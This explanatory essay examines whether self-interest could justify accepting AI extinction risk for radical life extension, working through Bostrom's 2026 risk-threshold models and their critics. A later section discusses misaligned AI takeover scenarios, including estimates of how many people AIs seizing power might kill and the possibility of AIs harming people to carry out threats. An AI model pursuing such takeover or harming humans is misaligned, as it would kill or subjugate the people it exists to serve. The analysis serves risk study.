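# Mortality, Life Extension and the Personal Case for Accepting Extinction Risk from AI

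## The question and the concepts it needs

Most people alive today can expect to die of aging or the diseases that come with it. Radical life extension means medicine that slows or reverses aging enough for people to live far beyond today's maximum lifespan, and no such medicine exists yet. Some writers on artificial intelligence think superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, could produce it within the lifetimes of people now living. Several of them also think superintelligence might kill everyone. These views raise the question of whether someone who cares about their own survival could rationally accept a sizeable chance of human extinction in exchange for a chance at a much longer life.

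Suppose a 33-year-old woman can expect to live to 73, and assume for now that her remaining 40 years are certain. She can keep them or trade them for a gamble in which she either dies today or lives for several centuries in good health. Whether she should accept depends on the odds, how long and how good the long life would be, whether better odds will come if she waits, and what she cares about besides herself. If the gamble is on superintelligence, a bad outcome also kills everyone else.

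In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses the same figure of 40 remaining years for the average living person, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). He also simplifies the arrival of superintelligence into a launch, a single moment when its developers deploy it and it either succeeds or causes catastrophe. He grants that the real process would probably be more gradual. The catastrophe risk is the probability that a launch kills everyone. Bostrom uses both "superintelligence" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) without drawing a sharp line between them, so this report uses "superintelligence" for both.

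### The arithmetic of a longer life

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the woman has a 50 percent chance of dying now and a 50 percent chance of living another 200 years, her expected remaining life is 100 years. She will not live 100 years in either case; that is the average among many people who take the same gamble. It beats 40, and it would go on beating 40 until the chance of death reached 80 percent, since a fifth of 200 is 40. That 80 percent is a risk threshold: the highest catastrophe risk at which launching still looks better, on a stated measure, than the alternative. (Bostrom's threshold on this measure is about 97 percent, because he assumes a far longer life after success.)

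A figure such as 40 years of remaining life is an average. It depends on the mortality hazard, the chance of dying in each year. If the hazard stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by it, so a hazard of 2.5 percent a year gives 40 years. In a large group facing that hazard, about 63 percent would die within 40 years and a few would live at least another 150 years. Real hazards rise steeply with age, so a constant hazard describes a whole population better than it describes any particular person. For life after a successful launch, Bostrom assumes a permanent hazard of about 0.07 percent a year, the current rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. This gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. People would still die, mostly from the accidents and other external causes that kill the young now, and about 7 percent would die in the first century.

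Years also differ in how good they are. Health economists account for this with the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which weights each year of life by its quality. If a year in full health counts as 1 and a year with a painful chronic illness counts as 0.7, then ten years with the illness come to 7 QALYs. Weights can exceed 1 if life becomes better than it is in full health today. Bostrom considers cases in which life after a successful launch is twice as good as life before it, so that 100 such years count as much as 200 ordinary ones.

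Pure time discounting means valuing a benefit less merely because it comes later. It excludes the chance of not living to enjoy the benefit, which the mortality hazard already covers. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a year of life half a century away has less than a quarter of the weight of the coming year. Under the constant hazards above, a life expectancy of 1,400 years shrinks to the equivalent of about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years shrinks to about 18. The longer life is 35 times as long but worth less than twice as much. Whether a rational person should discount their own future in this way is a separate question, but the gamble is much less attractive to anyone who does so at 3 percent.

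### Whose years count

All of these tools can be applied to one person or to billions, but they don't tell us whose years to count. Self-interested (or prudential) rationality means choosing what is best for oneself, regardless of what is best for others. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist or will exist whatever is chosen. An impersonal view also counts the interests of people who would exist only if humanity survives.

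Self-interest can favor an earlier AI launch for one person and a later one for another. Suppose developers could launch today with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, or wait ten years and launch with a 9 percent risk, and that a successful launch would save everyone still alive. A man of 85 would probably die during the delay, so out of pure self-interest he should oppose it. A healthy girl of ten would almost certainly survive the delay, and she should favor it because it slightly improves her chance of being saved.

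Under a person-affecting view, we add these interests together. At Bostrom's figure of about 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die over the ten years. Launching today saves, on average, 90 percent of roughly 8 billion people, or 7.2 billion. Waiting saves 91 percent of the roughly 7.4 billion who remain, or about 6.7 billion, which is nearly half a billion fewer. A one-percentage-point gain in safety would justify waiting only about 17 months.

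The same philosopher gives a very different answer from an impersonal standpoint. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should put reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of some comparably permanent ruin) ahead of speed, even though delay forgoes a vast number of lives. Our local supercluster of galaxies contains something like ten trillion stars. If each could sustain ten billion people, then every second of delay in settling them forgoes the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses a tiny fraction of the available time, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom judged a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk to be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

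The figures of 17 months and ten million years differ by a factor of about seven million, almost entirely because they count different people. The first rests on a crude headcount and the second on a very hopeful picture of space settlement, but no plausible correction to either would bring them close together. How much risk is worth taking "for humanity" therefore can't be determined without first specifying which humans are meant.

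The 2003 paper already contained the other side of the argument. In a short section on person-affecting views, Bostrom first supposed that no living person would survive long enough to benefit from advanced technology. Extinction would then cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a large disaster, but comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. He then argued that it would be overconfident to put the chance of living people surviving that long below, say, 1 percent, because technological forecasts tend to be poor. Given that chance, a utilitarian with a person-affecting view has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe, and has a reason to favor speed that other utilitarians lack.

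Under a person-affecting view, few future people count, even though somebody will be born whatever happens. Bostrom explained in a footnote that any choice large enough to shape the future also changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilizes which egg. Different choices therefore lead to different people, and almost no one not yet conceived would exist under all of them.

### How the argument developed

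In 2023, contributors to internet forums for people concerned with AI risk and effective altruism began to discuss the selfish version of the trade openly. One wanted superintelligence to arrive at the last possible moment that would still save them and those close to them. This contributor had never met anyone else who said this, and suspected that people might keep the view private because admitting to it makes them look bad. Another compared launching now, with a 50 percent risk of extinction, with launching in 70 years, with a 1 percent risk. They wrote that launching now might make sense for a 55-year-old thinking only of themselves, but would be "abhorrent" for anyone who counted future generations.

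In 2025 the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis, and called for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. Their online supplement to the book includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose first article would prohibit each party from developing superintelligence or allowing others to develop it within its borders. Yudkowsky and Soares still care about the potential benefits. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that never creating smarter-than-human minds would be a great tragedy, and Yudkowsky recalls spending several years trying to build AI as fast as possible.

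Yudkowsky and Soares also take up the argument from aging. They concede that delay would lead to more deaths, except that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people." This is mainly a claim about probability. If a launch now means near-certain death, even the most selfish 90-year-old gains almost nothing from haste, and they think the sick and dying would do better to rely on ordinary medical research, narrower AI tools and brain preservation. They also make a moral objection, but only to people who would knowingly risk every life on the planet for a small chance at their own immortality, which they call "mustache-twirling villainy."

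Bostrom answered the book's title in 2026 with a counterpart, "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." He pointed out that most people who have ever lived are already dead and that the rest of us are due to die within decades. He therefore compared developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for advanced heart disease. The patient may die in surgery, but refusing it won't keep them alive, so they must decide whether to have the operation and when. Bostrom rejected the common comparison to Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe.

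*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) develops at length the person-affecting half of Bostrom's 2003 paper and leaves out the impersonal half. In a preface to the forum version, Bostrom explains that he had planned to include an impersonal analysis but set it aside to keep the text from growing even longer. The two papers differ in whose interests they count. Bostrom has not changed his mind about extinction, though a reader who knows only the 2026 paper could easily think he had.

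The dispute remains open. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes on AI risk, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In September 2026, Miotti again urged governments to impose a ban (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

### Three questions that run together

Much of this debate involves people answering different questions. Some ask whether accepting extinction risk from AI would raise my life expectancy, others whether it is rational for me to want that, and others whether anyone may impose the risk on everybody. A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others.

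Life expectancy can be calculated from the probabilities, and most of the dispute is over what those probabilities are. Häggström, who is 58, worries that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he turns 65. He and Bostrom could agree completely about the value of a long life and still disagree about whether launching superintelligence quickly would give them one.

What it is rational to want depends on more than the average number of years. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and tails kills them at once. For the woman of 33, that is an even chance of 80 years or none, with an expected value of 40 years, the same as she has already. He adds that people may refuse even when heads brings an extra year, which gives the coin flip the higher expected value. It would be odd to call all of them irrational. People also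 want things for others. Bostrom distinguishes what is in a person's narrow interest from what that person prefers. For example, an old person with a beloved grandchild may want a slower timetable than would be best for them given their own health.

What anyone may do to everyone is a separate question. A heart patient consents to the operation, but launching superintelligence would affect eight billion people, including those who would refuse and those too young to be asked. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's own preferences and lets a social planner schedule the operation. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct or as his own all-things-considered view. He thought it might be one part of a more plausible view and wanted to know what followed from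 it. The paper likewise does not recommend any policy.

A person can answer these questions differently without being inconsistent. *The costs of caution*, an essay written in reply to calls for a moratorium on AI development, takes seriously the complaint that people with terminal illnesses cannot wait. Its author had hoped since the age of fifteen that science would advance fast enough for their grandparents to see great-great-grandchildren married. The grandparents were in their nineties by the time of the essay, and the author thought faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. The author still wanted AI development to slow down, because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high.

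## How much extinction risk a longer life expectancy can outweigh

In the simplest version of the gamble, which Bostrom calls a go/no-go model, developers either launch superintelligence today or never launch it. If they never launch it, the average living person has 40 years left. If they launch it today, everyone dies immediately with probability x, and otherwise everyone has a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. We then compare only the expected remaining life under the two options.

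Launching gives 1,400 years with probability 1 − x and no years with probability x. It therefore beats never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97 percent. Launching gives an expected 700 years at a catastrophe risk of 50 percent, 70 years at 95 percent, and 28 years at 98 percent. The 33-year-old woman has 40 years ahead of her without launching, so launching is better for her at the first two risk levels but worse at the third.

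The threshold is so high because success would multiply remaining life expectancy by 35, from 40 years to 1,400. A 1 in 35 chance of success, or 2.9 percent, is then enough to break even, so the risk of extinction can be as high as 97.1 percent. More generally, if success multiplies remaining life by k, the threshold is 1 − 1/k. Doubling remaining life justifies a risk of up to 50 percent on this measure, and a tenfold increase, to 400 years, justifies up to 90 percent. The threshold therefore depends heavily on whether success would bring decades or centuries. Gains beyond 1,400 years matter very little, since even a million years would raise the threshold by less than three percentage points.

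### Where the 1,400 years come from

Bostrom bases his post-launch risk of death, 0.07 percent a year, on healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries, whose annual mortality he puts at 0.05 to 0.08 percent.

The rule that turns a constant hazard m into a life expectancy L has a short derivation. Someone who gets through a year is in exactly the same position as at the start of it, with L years still to expect. So L is one year, plus another L for the fraction 1 − m who survive:

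L = 1 + (1 − m) × L

The solution is L = 1/m, which counts the year of death as a full year, but this makes no real difference on this scale. With m at 0.0007, L is 1,429 years, which Bostrom rounds to 1,400. The two ends of his range would give life expectancies of 1,250 and 2,000 years, with thresholds of 96.8 and 98 percent.

A few extremely long lives pull this average up. Half of the population would die within about 970 years, while about 6 percent would still be alive after 4,000.

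None of this is evidence that such medicine is possible. According to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026), Bostrom now estimates 1,200 to 1,400 years but stresses that the figure is hypothetical and has no clinical evidence behind it.

If aging is solved, though, Bostrom considers the figure conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young people today. It might even make it possible to run a person's mind on a computer and keep backup copies. One reader on LessWrong complained that the number looked arbitrary and that Bostrom could just as well have picked a million or a billion years. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that life expectancy can go up even when the risk is high.

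### The general threshold

Bostrom also gives a formula that works for other hazards and allows for changes in the quality of life. It has four inputs:

- m0 is the annual mortality hazard before a launch.
- m1 is the annual mortality hazard after a successful launch.
- q0 is the quality of a year of life before a launch.
- q1 is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

Since L = 1/m, quality-adjusted life expectancy is q0/m0 if nobody launches and q1/m1 if a launch succeeds. Launching immediately is better when

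(1 − x) × q1/m1 > q0/m0

which rearranges to

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

In the basic case, a year of life is equally good before and after, so q0 and q1 cancel. The hazard m0 is 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, and m1 is 1/1,400, or about 0.07 percent. Dividing m1 by m0 gives 0.029, and subtracting that from 1 gives the same 97 percent threshold as earlier.

Bostrom also considers a much smaller gain, in which superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, perhaps because it fails to solve aging. Life expectancy after success is then 60 years, and the annual risk of death falls only to about 1.7 percent. The threshold is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent, because a two-in-three chance of living 60 years is worth the same, on average, as living 40 years for certain.

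The table gives the thresholds for both of Bostrom's cases at three levels of quality. The middle row applies the same formula to a life expectancy of 200 years.

| Life expectancy after success | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 200 years | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

Quality makes the most difference when the gain in length is small. Doubling quality raises the threshold by 33 percentage points in the top row and by less than two in the bottom row.

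Life could also get worse. If years after a launch were only half as good as years today, 60 years would count as 30, and launching would be a mistake even with no risk. But 1,400 years would count as 700, and the threshold would still be 94 percent. Bostrom requires both quality weights to be positive, so the formula doesn't cover a future in which people live on but would be better off dead.

### What Bostrom meant the model to show

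In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom rejected reading the 97 percent as a recommendation, although the heading he gives his tables, "Acceptable AI-risk", encourages that reading. The exchange began when a reader drew out an implication of a footnote in which Bostrom points out that x can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The average is 42 years per person, the same as for a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone gets the long life. The model therefore ranks both above never launching.

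The reader expected most people to find the mass killing reprehensible. He or she argued that the gamble with everyone's lives is even worse, because the survivors of the killing could at least have descendants.

Bostrom replied that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" based on this model could be highly misleading. The model is only meant to show that, below that level, "launching superintelligence increases life expectancy under the given assumptions." It leaves out how the gains and losses are distributed and the possibility that each extra year is worth less than the last, which is partly why he built more complicated models. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers matched.

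This reply is fair for the go/no-go model, but the paper as a whole isn't neutral. In the abstract, Bostrom writes that even high probabilities of catastrophe "are often worth accepting." He bases that stronger claim on the later models, which include more factors but still count only the interests of existing people.

Bostrom explained that he made the point about life expectancy because he had seen some opponents of AI claim or imply the opposite. The model is an effective reply to someone who thinks that a 10 percent risk of extinction must shorten the average person's expected life, since under its assumptions launching at that risk gives an expected 1,260 years. But most people who object to a 10 percent risk probably have other reasons. They may think that nobody has the right to take such a risk, or that humanity's future is worth more than their own extra centuries, and the calculation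 has no bearing on either view.

The model also doesn't refute people who think a launch now would almost certainly kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, because it provides a threshold but no estimate of the actual risk. At a risk of 99 percent, launching gives an expected 14 years, well short of the 40 expected without it. In the PDF of his paper, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the version he posted on LessWrong, he uses "plausible" instead of "clear". "Plausible" is the better word, because the conclusion depends on how large the risk is.

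That probability is the chance that everyone dies, which could be lower than the chance that superintelligence is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Bostrom considers it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, so he suggests that the highest tolerable probability of misalignment could be above 97 percent, and plausibly as high as 100. This claim is much shakier, because it requires the survivors of a misaligned superintelligence to receive the long and healthy life too, and it's hard to see why they should expect to.

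A selfish person who would launch at a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if the only alternative were never launching should still care enormously about reducing that risk. When success is worth 1,400 years, each percentage point of risk removes 14 expected years. Cutting the risk from 20 percent to 10 percent therefore adds 140 expected years, more than three times what the average person has left today.

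### The assumptions behind the number

The 97 percent figure depends on several simplifying assumptions. Everyone who survives the launch is certain to get the longer life. Without superintelligence, nobody gets it, and remaining life expectancy stays at 40 years. All years count equally, however distant. The only alternative to launching now is never launching, so nobody can wait for the risk to fall. Each person cares only about their own years, so a parent gives no weight to what the gamble would do to their children. Any of these assumptions can be changed while keeping the basic method of comparing expected outcomes.

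The last assumption, that people care only about themselves, also affects what happens when AI becomes safer. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found it more worrying that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to gamble at even higher risks, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger of extinction. Suppose a developer cares only about his own life expectancy and will launch at any risk below Bostrom's threshold of 97 percent. The risk is now 99 percent, so he holds back. If someone then publishes a technique that cuts the risk to 90 percent, he launches, and everyone else faces a 90 percent chance of dying that they would not have faced without the technique.

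## What success or failure would mean for one person

So far we have assumed that if a launch doesn't kill everyone, each survivor gets about 1,400 years of life. For the woman of 33 to live that long, aging has to be treatable, the treatments have to arrive while she is still alive, and she has to be able to get them. If any of these conditions fails, she may have only the 40 years she could already expect, even if the launch is safe.

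Let s be the chance that a safe launch brings her the long life, and suppose that otherwise it changes nothing for her. A safe launch is then worth 1,400 × s + 40 × (1 − s) years, which simplifies to 40 + 1,360s. Launching beats never launching when

x < 1 − 40/(40 + 1,360s)

If s is 10 percent, a safe launch is worth 176 years and the threshold falls from 97 percent to about 77 percent. If s is 1 percent, a safe launch is worth less than 54 years and the threshold is about 25 percent. Moderate doubt has much less effect, since the threshold is still 94 percent when s is 50 percent. But several moderate doubts can combine to make s much lower, because the probabilities multiply. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance that aging is treatable, an 80 percent chance that treatment arrives in time and a 50 percent chance of getting access to it has an s of only 20 percent and a threshold of about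 87 percent.

### Whether medicine can stop aging

An adult's risk of dying in a given year doubles roughly every eight years. A treatment that halved the risk at every age would give the woman the risk of someone eight years younger and add a little under eight years to her life. Even cutting the risk by 90 percent at every age would add only about 25 years, because her risk would keep doubling. That would put her threshold a little under 40 percent. She could come anywhere near 1,400 years only if medicine stopped the doubling.

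S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* that radical life extension is not under way. They studied deaths from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed. They concluded that no more than about 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men are likely to reach 100 unless medicine can markedly slow biological aging. Bostrom expects superintelligence to make that possible. Past trends are good evidence about existing medicine but much weaker evidence about medicine that a superintelligence might invent.

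Some heads of AI companies are far more hopeful. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, and that people might then live to about 150. He called this "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but much of that increase came from saving infants and children, a gain that can't be repeated. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI might help end disease within about a decade. Both men have a commercial interest in optimism, and neither forecast amounts to 1,400 years of life. If the woman lived to 150, she would have 117 more years, which would put her threshold at 66 percent.

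Direct evidence from patients has only begun to appear. In June, Ledford (2026) reported in *World-first* that doctors had treated the first participant in a trial of cellular reprogramming, a technique meant to return aging cells to a younger state. The biologist Shinya Yamanaka found that four genes can turn adult cells back into something like embryonic ones. Reverting cells completely can cause tumors, so the American company Life Biosciences tries to stop partway, using three of the four genes and leaving out the one most closely linked to cancer.

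The company's therapy, ER-100, is for damage to the optic nerve. According to DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026), doctors injected the lowest dose into one eye of each of three glaucoma patients, who then took a daily antibiotic that switches the added genes on. By day 56, two of the three showed signs of a wider field of vision, and none had reported a serious side effect. 红星新闻's *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (2026) reported that an independent safety committee has since allowed the dose to be tripled for the next group. The "may" in Park's *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (2026) is sensible. Nobody yet knows whether the improvement will last once patients stop the antibiotic, and results from three eyes are very little evidence about rejuvenating a whole body.

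AI has a clearer role in rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine designed with AI to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Researchers then applied six "aging clocks", computer models that estimate a person's biological age from proteins in the blood (Öz, *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows*, 2026). In an analysis of 43 patients, all six clocks gave younger ages after 12 weeks on the drug (The News International, *AI-designed drug also slowed biological aging, study finds*, 2026).

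This result could mean that AI has slowed human aging, or only that the drug treated the patients' lung disease. Severe lung disease could itself make a patient's blood look older, in which case any effective lung drug would make it look younger again. Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, identified separating these two effects as the key problem. Even a real change in the clocks would not show that the patients will live longer. The result is a good reason to run a trial in healthy older people, but it doesn't justify raising s by much.

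### Whether treatments arrive in time and reach her

A newly designed drug still has to be tested in people. The biotechnology trade group BIO and its partners analyzed drug development from 2011 to 2020 and found that drugs took about ten and a half years on average to go from a first human trial to approval. Only about 8 percent of the drugs that entered trials were approved. If ER-100 succeeds at the average pace, patients outside trials will be able to get it around the end of 2036, and only for eye diseases.

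Researchers could show faster that a treatment worked if its effect were dramatic. In rich countries, roughly 5 percent of 80-year-olds die within a year. If researchers gave 1,000 of them a therapy that halved the risk of death and gave another 1,000 a placebo, they would expect about 25 deaths in the first year instead of 50, a large enough difference to notice. No short trial could show that the effect would last for centuries, but very old people might reasonably take the treatment without that evidence.

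Bostrom treats this delay inconsistently. He doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce deaths, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world. Yet in his models the risk of death drops to its new low level as soon as a launch succeeds. A superintelligence would presumably be better at designing trials and building factories, but it would still have to learn how human bodies respond over time.

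Allowing for a delay between launch and the arrival of treatments, however, makes surprisingly little difference for the average person. Suppose the treatments arrive 20 years after launch and the annual risk of death stays at 2.5 percent until then. About 61 percent of people would live to receive them. A safe launch would still be worth around 865 years per person, and the threshold for acceptable extinction risk would be 95 percent. The delay would be far worse for a man of 85, who would almost certainly die before the treatments arrived.

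Each treatment also only needs to keep the woman alive until the next one arrives. Writers on aging use the term "longevity escape velocity" for the point at which medicine adds more than a year of remaining life with each passing year. Relying on successive treatments makes a very long life more plausible than if aging had to be solved in one step, but it requires decades of uninterrupted progress.

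Access could matter more than delay. One LessWrong reader asked why Bostrom's arithmetic always gives everyone the longer life. If only one person in ten gets it and nothing changes for the rest, the threshold for the average person is 77 percent. But if everyone already knows who will be treated, that threshold applies to nobody. Out of pure self-interest, the tenth who will be treated should accept a risk of up to 97 percent, and the others should accept none, because they would be risking their 40 years to lengthen somebody else's life.

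It is hard to predict who would be in the lucky tenth. Superintelligence might make treatment so cheap that withholding it would be pointless, or it might give a few people so much power that everyone else depends on their goodwill. A person who expects to be rich or well connected should have a higher s than a farm laborer in a poor country, even if the two agree on the biology.

### A long life without superintelligence

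The other side of the comparison needs the same treatment. Never launching superintelligence would not stop medical research, and the woman has decades in which to benefit from it. Let a be the chance that she gets the same long life anyway. Never launching is then worth 40 + 1,360a years, and the threshold becomes

x < 1 − (40 + 1,360a)/(40 + 1,360s)

If a safe launch is certain to bring the long life and *a* is 30 percent, never launching is worth 448 years and the threshold is 68 percent. The table combines different values of *a* with different chances that a safe launch brings the long life. "None" means that launching would be a mistake even if it carried no risk.

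| Chance of the long life after a safe launch | No chance without superintelligence | 1% chance without it | 10% chance without it | 30% chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 96% | 87% | 68% |
| 50% | 94% | 93% | 76% | 38% |
| 10% | 77% | 70% | 0% | None |
| 1% | 25% | 0% | None | None |

When s and a are both sizable, the threshold is close to 1 − a/s. The length of the long life then hardly matters, because either path could lead to it. If s is 50 percent and a is 30 percent, extending the long life from 1,400 years to a million would raise the threshold only from 38 to 40 percent.

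Modest medical progress barely changes the result. If ordinary research were certain to give the woman exactly 20 more years, never launching would be worth 60 years, and the threshold would still be about 96 percent if a successful launch were certain to give her 1,400. Never launching becomes much more attractive only if there is a real prospect of radical life extension from ordinary research. Olshansky's pessimism can therefore support either side. If it applies to all possible medicine, s is low and so is the threshold. If it applies only to medicine without superintelligence, a is close to zero and the selfish case for launching is strongest.

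Bostrom gives no estimate of a. DaystarEld, a LessWrong user, thought this a glaring omission in a paper so concerned with the people who die every day, and asked how likely biotechnology is to offer another route to a very long life in the next 20, 30 or 40 years. A defender of the paper pointed out that Bostrom does model a sharp fall in mortality before launch. DaystarEld replied that Bostrom works out the consequences of such a fall but never considers how likely it is, even though he models the progress of AI safety in great detail.

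Bostrom answered that he had added some remarks elsewhere in the discussion, but "nothing numerical". There he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a later launch optimal for existing people. He thought that technical progress had been slow so far, that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and that it would be hard for expensive treatments to make a difference worldwide. He also mentioned the danger of civilization collapsing or going badly off course before superintelligence arrives.

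DaystarEld has the better of this exchange. In the paper, Bostrom writes that anti-aging breakthroughs without superintelligence are more plausible if it is still several decades away. But "never launch" is the longest timeline of all, so by his own reasoning a should be above zero in the go/no-go model. It is much less clear that it should be as high as 30 percent. Three glaucoma patients and a set of blood tests can't support such a figure for a life of many centuries. Even 10 percent seems generous for someone of 60, though perhaps not for a child. (The prospect of a breakthrough can also justify launching later instead of never, and anyone who trusts brain preservation has a further alternative.)

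### Takeovers that leave survivors

Failure may also vary more than the go/no-go model assumes, because a misaligned superintelligence could take control of the world without killing everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of all living people would die and the chance of extinction would be about 25 percent. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

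Greenblatt's main argument is that even a very slight wish to spare humans could be enough for AIs to keep us alive. AIs expanding their industry at full speed might boil the oceans or use up the biosphere, killing people as a by-product. But he thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. He puts the chance that AIs would have such a wish at perhaps 85 percent, and the chance that it would fail to save us anyway at around 20 percent. It could fail because the AIs might be impatient, locked in a race with each other, or never get round to it.

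After some adjustments, this gives a 15 percent chance of extinction from industrial expansion. Greenblatt adds about 4 percentage points for AIs that actively want to kill people and about 5 for killing during the takeover, which brings his total to roughly 25 percent. In the remaining cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, whose forum comments Bostrom cites, put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50 percent. He noted that humans devote far more than a trillionth of their resources to minor goals, including the welfare of creatures that have no power over them, and saw no good reason to be confident that AIs would care less than that. Soares replied that there are many ways to care slightly about something like human wishes, and that most of them would not leave people alive and well. For example, an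 AI might grant careless wishes that ruin the people who make them, or change people beyond recognition. Neither man had much evidence beyond the single example of human beings, so their disagreement is a good reason to avoid very high or very low estimates.

If a takeover kills half of all people and the survivors live out their usual 40 years, failure gives the woman 20 years on average instead of none. This raises the highest probability of a takeover she could tolerate, and the increase is larger when she expects less from success. If success is certain to give her 1,400 years, the limit rises only from 97 to about 99 percent. If s is 10 percent, it rises from 77 to 87 percent, and if s is 1 percent, from 25 to about 40 percent.

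Greenblatt's notes don't support Bostrom's suggestion that even a 100 percent chance of misalignment might be tolerable. Greenblatt estimates how many people AIs would kill but says little about how long or how well the survivors would live.

### Outcomes worse than death

Survival could also be worse for the woman than death. The selfish thresholds are based on her losing at most the 40 years she has left, but prolonged suffering could be a greater loss. Medicine that could keep her healthy for centuries could also be used to keep her alive that long against her will.

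Suppose that nine out of ten failed launches kill her and the tenth leaves her alive for 1,400 years in misery, with each year as bad as a good year is good. The highest chance of failure she could tolerate then falls from 97 to 88 percent. If each year of misery is ten times as bad as that, the threshold falls to 49 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but a fairly small share of terrible outcomes can greatly lower even a very high threshold.

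Greenblatt thinks AIs are unlikely to actively want to harm people, but he notes that they might do so to carry out a threat, which would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. One participant in the debate with Christiano said that, from a purely selfish standpoint, he might rather have a misaligned AI kill everyone than face whatever mixture of desires it had about humans. He also worried that readers told of a 50 percent chance of death would imagine the other 50 percent as a comfortable retirement. Christiano doubted that misaligned AI was the main source of the very worst outcomes.

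People might be a more likely source. A critic of Bostrom's paper argued that powerful people could align superintelligence with themselves and then rule everyone else forever. Another reader objected that servitude makes no economic sense once machines do every job better. The critic answered that powerful people also want to feel dominant, and a third commenter doubted that anyone would restrain the cruelest of them. Such a launch would count as a technical success, since the AI would do what its owners wanted. But it could be worse than extinction for the woman, so she can't assume that solving alignment would make a launch safe for her.

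### Current estimates of the risk

People who work on AI give widely varying estimates of the chance of catastrophe, most of them far below 97 percent. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, in 2024 put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent in early 2025. Later that year, Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of extinction.

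Most of these figures don't measure x, because the survey questions covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and Amodei's phrase could cover many other outcomes. If we read his 25 percent as the chance of a takeover and accept Greenblatt's guesses, the chance of extinction is only about 6 percent, and the woman's own chance of being killed is about 12 or 13 percent. None of the figures estimates the risk of launching superintelligence today, which is presumably higher than the risk of launching it after further safety work.

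Suppose, though, that x is 25 percent. If she has no hope of a very long life without superintelligence, launching raises her life expectancy as long as s is at least about 1 percent. If she has a 10 percent chance without it, s must be above 14 percent, and if she has a 30 percent chance, above 41 percent. As a rough rule, her chance of surviving the launch and then getting a very long life must be greater than her chance of getting one without superintelligence. Someone who accepts Amodei's estimate of the danger can therefore reject the gamble on purely selfish grounds, if they are hopeful enough about ordinary medicine or doubtful enough that the benefits of superintelligence would reach them.

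## Why longer life justifies more risk than greater wealth
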